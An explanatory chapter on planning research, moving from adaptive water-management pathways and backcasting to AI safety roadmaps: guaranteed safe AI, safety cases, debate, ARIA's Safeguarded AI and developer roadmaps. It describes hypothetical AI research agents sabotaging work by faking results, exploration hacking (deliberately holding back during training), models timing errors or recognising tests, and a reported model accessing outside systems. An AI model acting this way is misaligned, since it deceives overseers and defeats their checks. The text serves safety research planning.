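These protections help when planners lack knowledge. When conditions may change, planners can decide in advance what would make them switch plans. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example.

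The planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its tipping point. They then draw a map, similar to an underground railway map, showing which measures could follow when one reaches its tipping point. Finally, they choose what to monitor (signposts) and the values at which somebody has to act (triggers).

The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during construction, so work has to start when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, work has to start at 20. Planners therefore need to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level.

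Unlike a decision point, which has a set date, a trigger depends on a condition. A town that ties spending to sea level, for example, can put it off for decades if the sea rises slowly. A research programme can use triggers for outside events, such as a competitor's result or a fall in the price of a material, and keep dated decision points for its own experiments.

The method has two main weaknesses. It needs a signal that appears early enough to act on, and a sudden change may come without one. It also requires keeping the alternatives available, which costs money. The town, for instance, has to keep the land for a new dike free of houses.

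### What happened after the backcasts

Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt tested whether anyone acts on this kind of plan. In *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011), they followed up three Dutch projects five to ten years after they had finished:

- Novel Protein Foods, the study of meat substitutes, had substantial follow-up, including a new university research programme and further work in companies.
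- A project on combining farming with other uses of rural land also led to further work.
- A project on how households could shop, cook and eat more sustainably led to very little.

Quist and colleagues concluded that participatory backcasting can have lasting effects but doesn't produce them automatically. Even the successful projects changed only niches, small areas of activity where people try out alternatives. None had transformed the country's food system or its countryside. Follow-up was more likely where the people involved were committed to the vision and supported by organisations.

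Three projects are a small sample, and two of the three researchers had helped to develop the method. There was also no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much would have happened anyway. The British meat substitute Quorn, for instance, had been on sale since 1985, several years before the Dutch study began. The safest conclusion is that a good vision isn't enough to make anyone act. Before a backcasting project ends, its organisers should know who will take the next step and who will pay for it.

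### When to plan backward and when to explore

Planners can choose an approach for each requirement in the tree instead of one for the whole programme. For each requirement, they can ask whether specialists can state what result would meet it and, if so, whether those specialists can describe a route they believe would work.

| What specialists can describe | What to do | What to put a date on |
|---|---|---|
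| The result and a route | Plan backward | The result |
| The result but no convincing route | Run several different routes on a small scale | The test that will decide between them |
| Neither | Explore, within a broad problem | The next review |

Planners can first budget for the requirements that have a known route, funding them just fast enough to be ready when the rest of the programme needs them. Most of the remaining money should go to the requirements without a convincing route, because they are likely to decide whether the programme succeeds.

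The planners should also reserve some resources for work that serves no listed requirement, in case the list is wrong. Ten per cent is a reasonable start, though this is a judgement and no study establishes the right figure. They can then adjust the reserve using a small version of Hindsight. Once a year, they list the results the programme has used, from both inside and outside, and count how many were missing from the plan. If 12 out of 40 (30%) were missing, the reserve should probably grow. If almost none were missing for several years, the planners can safely reduce it, provided the programme is still making progress on its hardest requirements.

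## From verifiable AI safety to research problems

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their systems by testing them, including by asking people to try to make them misbehave. Testing can find faults but can't show that none are left. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI spent months evaluating it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

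People who want stronger evidence that AI systems are safe have proposed two end states. One is a quantitative guarantee, a mathematically derived limit on the chance that a system causes harm. The other is a safety case that independent reviewers accept. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both are still distant for the most capable general-purpose systems, so planners have to work backward from these end states to identify the research needed.

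### A guarantee built from three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

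One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier would have to show that the risk of approving a dangerous sequence stays below an agreed limit.

The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. If the proof covers 1,000 steps, the chance that the system really meets the specification is at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 10,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

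They also rank how much assurance different versions of each part would give. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and a standard set of tests reaches only level 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### What an outsider could check

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The argument in a safety case can draw on proofs, tests, design decisions, staff procedures and limits on how people use the system. A quantitative AI guarantee could therefore be one piece of evidence in a safety case.

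| | Quantitative guarantee | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check | Whether the proof is valid, what the specification forbids, and what the world model assumes | Whether each claim follows from the ones below it, whether the evidence supports it, and how the developer answers known objections |
| An outsider has to trust | That the world model matches reality, and that the running machine is the one the proof describes | That the developer has disclosed unfavourable evidence, and that the reviewers are competent and independent |

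A proof may be extremely hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check that it is valid, so rival companies or states could accept it without taking each other's word. A safety case demands more judgement, because two competent reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree. But it can cover matters that nobody has put into mathematics, such as whether a company's staff will read the alarms from its monitoring system.

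### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued against relying on guarantees. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a modelled system meets its specification, but the physical world may not behave as the symbols in the proof do. Many of the threats that worry people most involve systems such as the human body, which nobody can model in enough detail to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Somebody also has to inspect the physical machine, because a proof can't show that the machine's owner hasn't altered it.

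Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection about complexity. They say a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that an AI system could carry out an elaborate and dangerous plan only if accurate prediction were possible, and then people could build accurate world models too. Their third argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

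The point about explicit assumptions is convincing. Including uncertainty is also sensible, but it may make a guarantee too weak to use. A proof that a system has at most a 40% chance of causing a disaster wouldn't justify deploying it. The argument from dangerous plans is less persuasive, because causing damage can take much less knowledge than proving that none will occur. A vandal can damage a power station while knowing less about it than its safety engineer does. An accurate model might also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

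Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade off accuracy against ease of understanding. They suggest describing a range of things people might do and proving the system is safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything useful.

Specifications are difficult to write because "harm" is vague. A developer may have to use a proxy, which a powerful system could satisfy while still causing harm.

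Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can work for large, general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software. The best answer is to verify the network's output instead of the network itself. For example, if an AI system translates a program into another programming language, the verifier only has to prove that the new program does the same thing as the old one, regardless of how the AI system wrote it.

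That works for code, but the equivalent proof is much harder to picture for a household robot that must never hurt anyone. For now, a guarantee looks like a realistic end state for narrow tasks whose outputs a program can check, and a very ambitious one for a general assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend narrow early projects, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

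### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case alongside the design and update it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

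A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Feakins and colleagues also see a gap in the argument for AI safety cases. Supporters cite the record of safety cases in other industries, but that record doesn't support the AI versions if they leave out the techniques behind it.

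This criticism applies most to arguments that a finished model lacks some dangerous ability, and less to arguments based on how developers train and continue to supervise a system. The document's purpose also matters, because a regulator shouldn't approve a system if part of the argument is missing, whereas a missing part is useful information for someone planning research. The engineers' advice to begin with a list of hazards is still relevant to research planning, because a planner who begins with a favourite technique may notice only the hazards it addresses.

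### Sketch the argument and mark the holes

In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an agenda that uses safety cases to plan research. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The team believed that no known technique would do this reliably for systems beyond human level. Its method has four steps:

1. Choose a promising approach to alignment.
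2. Write a safety-case sketch, which is the argument a developer would make if the approach worked, with the missing parts marked.
3. Turn each missing part into a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science.
4. Find people in that field who don't yet work on alignment, and fund them.

This is backcasting with an argument as the end state. The team hoped it would let many people work in parallel. A mathematician can prove a theorem about one hole without knowing how to secure a data centre, if the sketch states what the theorem may assume. The team thought existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

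The team began with honesty because a dishonest system could conceal its other faults. People could also use an honest system to help with the rest of alignment research, with less fear that it would sabotage the work.

### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

The team's worked example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical AI agent, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger it covers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and does what would take people one or two weeks. The agent then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

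The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person, or a model that imitates human judgements, picks the winner. Training adjusts both systems to win more often. To save time, the debaters split the answer into smaller claims and follow only one at each stage, until they reach a question the judge can settle.

For example, one system might write a complicated program while the other looks for faults in it. Their dispute might narrow to a single function, then to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the program.

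The safety case makes four claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers.
3. The system continues to behave this way in use.
4. Being right most of the time is safe enough in this setting.

### Has the system learned the game?

The argument for debate assumes that training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing how it argues. The team wants to combine this argument with an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training process will meet a specification with only a small error rate if it has enough resources, such as training time, good data and reliable human judgements.

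An asymptotic guarantee concerns the process that produces a system, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee for the system itself. The team chose asymptotic guarantees as a middle course because it thought tests on current models might be too weak and full formal verification too hard. The weak point of an asymptotic guarantee is that its proof may not show how much training a real system needs. Resolution, a non-profit that members of the team helped to found in 2026, notes that such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It aims to prove theorems under assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

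The main obstacle to this first claim is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids certain successful strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument. Scores would stop rising and training would look complete, even though better play was possible.

Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to rule out a debater holding back. One test they propose is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They also suspect that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box for that claim empty.

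### Does the game reward correct answers?

Developers need debate for questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't check its answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch, which would take far too many resources to run. The developers have to show that this process would usually find the truth and that debate gives nearly the same answers.

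The imaginary process can itself go wrong. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Judges may also share biases. Some truths have no step-by-step proof that a judge could follow. This could be a serious problem in research, where experts often rely on intuition about what will work.

Debate can also fail to match the imaginary process, mainly because of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time, even if both know it exists. Researchers had run into this problem in earlier debate experiments.

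*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains obfuscation in debate with an example about prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell whether a very large number is prime, but if it isn't, nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent has run the quick test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but has to choose one to challenge without knowing which. If the opponent chooses a range with no factors, the dishonest debater can defend its claim about that range truthfully and win.

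### A debate in which hiding the flaw doesn't pay

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and labels it too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The prover gains only if the label is correct, and it gains more if the estimate's error is larger. At the last stage, human judgement replaces the estimates.

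Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator assigns a probability of 0.9 to each subclaim being true and 0 to all ten being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so its estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next stage, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover earns almost nothing for concealing the flaw.

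They prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can beat any estimator, and that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that can beat it on average without needing vastly more computing power.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 4%. By contrast, if a proof needs all 100 of its steps to be right, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

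When the prover has only an unstable argument, it loses even if its answer is correct, which makes the system unhelpful but not unsafe. Nobody yet knows how many useful research questions have stable arguments.

The amount of computation may also be a problem. In the theorem, the limit on the estimator's work grows about eightfold for each extra subclaim in a stage. The reward for honesty also shrinks as debates get deeper. With the drug example's factor of 4 and a depth of 5, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, though the reward in the last stage can be as high as 1. Such a weak signal may be hard to learn from in training.

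### Does it last, and is "mostly right" enough?

Even if training works, the agent may behave differently in new situations after deployment. Buhl and colleagues address this third claim by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Debates still score its actions and answers, and the developers regularly retrain it. A separate copy of the model checks each finished paper through repeated debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate.

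The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each action has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million.

But an average of 0.1% is also consistent with ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. The alignment team noted in its agenda that a sufficiently advanced system might control when its errors occur. Developers therefore have to show that the error limit holds within each run. Resetting the data centre helps by making it harder for the agent to spread sabotage over several runs.

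Neither claim holds where one action could cause a catastrophe, because retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept this, but hope developers could use a system like theirs, under careful restrictions, to do the alignment research needed for more dangerous systems.

### What the four claims add up to

For simplicity, the sketch treats each claim as either true or false, though Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should use probabilities. If each of the four claims has a 0.9 chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A 0.9 chance for each claim is generous, given that the evidence boxes are empty. If the first claim has only a 0.5 chance and the others stay at 0.9, the chance that all four are true falls to about 0.36.

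The claims probably aren't independent. An agent that can hold back during training might also hold back during the retraining that supports the third claim. If those two claims are either both true or both false, three independent conditions remain, and the probability that all the claims hold is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

These figures show how much confidence in the system's safety the argument alone could justify. The probability that the system is safe may be higher, because it might be safe even if the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of evidence, such as behavioural tests. A second, independent argument that also had a 0.66 chance of being sound would raise the chance that at least one is sound to about 0.88. The gain would be smaller if both arguments failed whenever the system could recognise that it was being tested.

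### Problems for other fields

The alignment team's agenda turns the holes in the sketch into more specific problems. These are some of them:

| Hole in the argument | Problem for specialists |
|---|---|
| Many arguments may be unstable | Find a theorem that shows how to turn an unstable chain of reasoning into a stable one |
| A system may hold back in training | Train a model to do this deliberately, then test ways to detect and prevent it |
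| Judges may make the same mistakes | Design a debate that reports uncertainty when a small share of wrong judgements could reverse the answer |
| A system may choose a harmful answer from many valid ones | Find a way of choosing among valid answers that the system can't exploit |

A reader of the agenda objected that some of these pieces are nearly as big as the original problem. The reader argued that almost any error could count as systematic in a detailed enough model of human judgement. In reply, the author narrowed the problem by assuming that judges are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions and asking what a debate can still establish. That gives theorists something definite to work on, but someone still has to find out whether real judges are wrong that rarely.

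### What has changed since May 2025

The most visible progress has been on the problem of obfuscated arguments. The new form of debate was still unpublished in May 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues released their proof the following month. Three theoretical computer scientists later found and corrected an error in how the main theorem defined stability, and they are now co-authors of the July 2026 version. The correction is a good sign for the method because specialists could check one piece of the argument in detail. But anyone who marked the problem as solved in 2025 was relying on a faulty proof.

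The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find the winning strategies, so the first claim still needs its own evidence. The agenda's author wrote in the discussion below it that the exercise had suggested exploration hacking might be a larger part of the whole problem than previously thought, though perhaps a tractable one.

The Alignment Project has awarded more money than the UK AI Security Institute first announced. The institute's *We are now the AI Security Institute* lists the project's launch on 30 July 2025, as a fund of over £15 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The project's backers include governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026. Counting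 how many of the empty boxes in the sketch now contain evidence that reviewers accept would measure progress better than these totals.

The people behind the method have also become less committed to any single approach. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single approach to alignment was "all that likely to work". He left in 2026 to start Resolution with colleagues from the alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to pursue several approaches at once, with 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million that it has yet to raise.

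That is a reasonable response when specialists can describe the result they want but have no convincing way to reach it. Work on one approach may also help with another. For example, learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach, which is needed to support the first claim in the debate sketch.

### Starting from present models, or from a list

Other researchers work forward from current models. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering them and more into practical safety problems. Its researchers choose a problem that matters for advanced AI, then find a task on a current model that tests whether a method helps.

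This gives them quick feedback and lets them drop a method that doesn't work. The debate sketch lacks this advantage for several of its claims. However, success on today's models doesn't show what else a developer would need before trusting a more capable one. The approach can guide the next few months of work, but someone must connect the results to an end state to produce a plan for reaching verified safety.

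The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) starts from a broad survey of needs and draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It groups research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient. Resilience is a separate heading for the first time because a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention isn't enough.

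The main strength of this list is its breadth. The debate sketch covers one agent in one data centre, while the consensus also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child sexual abuse material and models that anyone can download, so it can reveal hazards that a sketch built around one technique would miss. Bengio and colleagues also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, developers lack a reason to use the methods, and more research won't give them one.

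The consensus isn't a plan either. It lists priorities by policy area but gives no dates, thresholds or order of work, and nothing shows that meeting them all would be enough. This is understandable, since getting 100 people to agree on which problems should wait is much harder than getting them to agree that a problem matters.

One of Bengio and colleagues' priorities is safety evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. In the debate sketch, such evaluations would help support the claims that the system has learned the game and that its behaviour lasts. A team could try them on present models now. To make the priority part of a roadmap, a planner would still need to specify how often an evaluation must catch a model that is deliberately hiding its behaviour, who will run the test, and which use of AI will have to wait if it fails.

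## Running and revising an AI safety roadmap

Safeguarded AI is a British research programme that aims to produce mathematical guarantees of safety. It has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its directors have already rewritten its published plan, so it is an example of how such a plan can change once work begins. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, launched the programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. He was also the lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier proves that a system meets a specification according to a world model.

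### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI safely behind a "gatekeeper". This is an AI system that works out what another AI system's actions would do in the real world and keeps it within agreed limits. One of his suggested uses was balancing an electricity grid, which would work roughly like this:

1. General-purpose AI models help engineers describe the grid mathematically and write a specification. It might limit the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
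2. Other versions of the models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it.
3. Developers train the controller in a way that makes such proofs easier to find.
4. If a safety check fails during operation, a backup controller takes over. It performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a common objection. The dates in the table come from ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*.

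| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can specify safety in the real world | Tools that let experts without mathematical training build models and specifications | Language specified by September 2026, software finished by September 2027 |
| 2. Machine learning | A provably safe system couldn't compete | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Early 2026 to the end of 2027 |
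| 3. Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in practice | Two to four uses chosen by July 2026, products or pilots by the end of 2027 |

The call offered £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. By comparison, Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* lists up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, split across 10 to 16 awards.

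Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would convince scientists, and through them governments and companies, that safeguarded AI was practical enough for everyone to agree to use it. He illustrated this with a simple game, estimating that people then expected the safe route to take 30 years and to give 3% of the value of unrestricted AI. With those beliefs, no player wants to cooperate. If the route takes less than 15 years and gives more than 5% of the value, each player does best to follow it as long as the others do. He hoped a successful programme would shift beliefs to about 13 years and 6%. These figures are rough assumptions, and even success would have left beliefs only just inside the range where his model predicts cooperation.

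The plan had some sensible precautions. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. After early readers questioned whether the results would be usable, he also brought forward the work with future users, which he had scheduled last.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning work

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every leading general-purpose model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a separate team seemed much less valuable.

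The decision was informal and seems to have been made well before the announcement. Close to the 1 October application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they just stopped. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications such as power grids. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a different reason for this. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to AI than a general chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved the assumption. The first-round projects continued. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more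 than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

### What the May 2026 plan changed

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her new plan, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moved the £18 million to the tools. She argued that AI systems now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. One of her examples is a 16,000-line biology program that an AI model rewrote by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

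| Part of the plan | Before | From May 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of AI capability | A new non-profit adapts general models | General models, used with ARIA's tools | Route |
| First applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar | Cybersecurity, with physical systems later | Route |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | Nothing |
| Main results | A safeguarded AI system in practical use | An open-source toolkit and examples of verified systems | End state of the programme |
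| Wider purpose | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society better able to withstand harm from AI | Wider end state |

The most important difference is what the programme tries to verify first. Dalrymple wanted proofs about how an AI system behaves, while Ammann starts with proofs about the software that AI systems write. She still hopes to verify neural networks that control physical equipment, but later.

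The new plan also relies more on the AI systems that the old one was designed to contain. A separate checker can verify an AI system's proofs, so nobody has to trust them blindly. But the systems still have to be useful and reasonably cooperative, and Ammann lists among her open questions whether people can assume the most capable models will remain steerable through 2030.

The cancellation left the end date unchanged but disrupted some of the dependencies between tasks. The machine-learning organisation was due to approve the software's requirements in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in the second half of 2027. Somebody else now has to do both jobs, and Ammann says the programme still has to work out who will maintain the toolkit after the programme ends.

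### Good steering or a weak first plan?

The decision to stop the machine-learning phase looks like good management. ARIA hadn't signed a contract, so it kept nearly all the money, and it explained its reasons publicly. Some of the burden fell on applicants, because ARIA had asked each of them for a proposal of 30 to 50 pages and conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

Another weakness of the first plan was that nobody had decided in advance how much progress in general AI would make the machine-learning phase unnecessary, so the decision depended on a colleague asking the right question. A hypothetical trigger would be to cancel the phase if an off-the-shelf model could produce usable models of seven out of ten test grids by June 2025. ARIA came close to having such a trigger. In its call for proposals, it asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools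 already did the work, then predict how much improvement would come from their own research and how much from general progress. ARIA could have made that comparison itself before inviting proposals.

Better general models may also not replace everything that ARIA gave up. They can write better proofs, but they don't provide the kind of organisation ARIA had wanted, with world-class cybersecurity and an independent board whose only mission was to make decisions in the interest of society.

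The change in the wider end state needs its own justification. In November 2025 ARIA said its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged. Six months later, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Resilience was already one of Dalrymple's aims, so Ammann kept one part of the original purpose and gave up another.

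Faster AI progress is a good reason to change the plan, but it doesn't show that secure software is an adequate substitute for an agreement about powerful AI. Secure software protects a water company from hackers, whether or not they use AI. It doesn't stop another company from deploying an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who supported the programme because of the gatekeeper agreement should judge the new plan as a different proposal.

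### What HACMS and seL4 show

Ammann's main evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA isn't a neutral judge of the programme's importance.

The HACMS teams rebuilt the software of vehicles such as drones using formally verified components. One was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer). Professional attackers then tried to break in. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In one test, the attackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera, but couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

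This is strong evidence because the attackers were trying to find faults that the proofs had missed. But the original seL4 kernel had only about 9,000 lines of code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof, including building the tools for it. The proof effort has generally grown too fast for larger systems, and Ammann hopes AI will solve this problem.

Verifying an AI system is much harder, for several reasons:

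- People wrote seL4 and kept it small so that they could verify it. A large neural network contains billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.
- Engineers can state precisely that one program must not read another's memory without permission. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a general assistant to do no harm.
- The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described. A proof about an AI system's effects would also need a model of the people and physical equipment it affects.

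The proof for seL4 also doesn't cover what the programs running on it do, so an AI system running on seL4 could still give someone dangerous advice. For now, verified software can offer AI developers better containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. A verified barrier would help if a model got out by exploiting a programming error, but not if staff had given it the wrong permissions.

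Ammann hopes to close part of the remaining gap with certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, a ball rolling in a round bowl has a total energy that depends on its height and speed. If one can show that friction keeps reducing this energy until the ball rests at the bottom, there is no need to calculate every path it might take. Engineers use similar quantities, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a control system settles down. An AI system could search for such a function for a neural network that controls a power grid, and a small trusted program could check it. This would be a real advance, but "the grid remains stable" is a far simpler specification than "the assistant does no harm".

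ARIA now funds teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Its current page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight-week work cycles in which a separate partner attacks each team's system. ARIA had not announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call when it opened the current one.

An outside attacker is a better judge of a verified system than the team that wrote the proof. But Ammann plans to keep redefining what counts as ambitious as AI improves, which is sensible for choosing new projects but makes progress harder to measure. If the programme also kept a fixed list of systems to verify, such as a specific firewall and grid controller, anyone could count how many it had completed.

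### How AI developers plan

Developers have their own plans for making AI safe. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote an early one, *The Checklist* (2024), as a personal view and not a company commitment. He worked back from AI systems that could do any remote job as well as a person, and from the still more capable systems that might follow within months or years.

Bowman tied his goals to stages of AI capability instead of dates. Before the first stage, for example, developers would need to largely solve the problem of training AI systems at that stage to do what the developers intend. They would also need safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if a system was trying to cause it. He left the checklist empty for the final stage, when AI systems are broadly superhuman, because he thought it would be too late by then to fix any major problem still unsolved.

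Bowman's method for choosing research resembles the UK AI Security Institute's safety-case sketches. Anthropic would keep a few draft safety cases, update them often, and prioritise research likely to fill a gap in one of them. He also wanted respected outside organisations to judge the finished cases, and Anthropic to be ready to pause development if it couldn't make its systems safe.

Dividing a roadmap into stages avoids having to guess dates, but the stages can be hard to recognise. Bowman expected the first stage to arrive gradually and perhaps end abruptly, so a team might not learn that it was late until the next stage had begun.

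Anthropic adopted dated goals in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and report on its progress. The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments", and its section on the roadmap sets no penalty for missing one. The table compares some of the goals, as Anthropic (2026) listed them on 19 October, with Bowman's checklist and a recent decision at OpenAI.

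| Goal | Date | Judge | If missed | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman: train the first human-level systems to behave as intended | Before they arrive | Anthropic's board, ideally with outside bodies | Pause | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026 |
| Anthropic: find ways past its safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | No set penalty | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
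| Anthropic: work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Anthropic | No set penalty | "Broadly achieved" |
| Anthropic: check its models and training data against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic | No set penalty | Retired on 19 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | No set penalty | In progress |
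| Anthropic: make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic | No set penalty | In progress |
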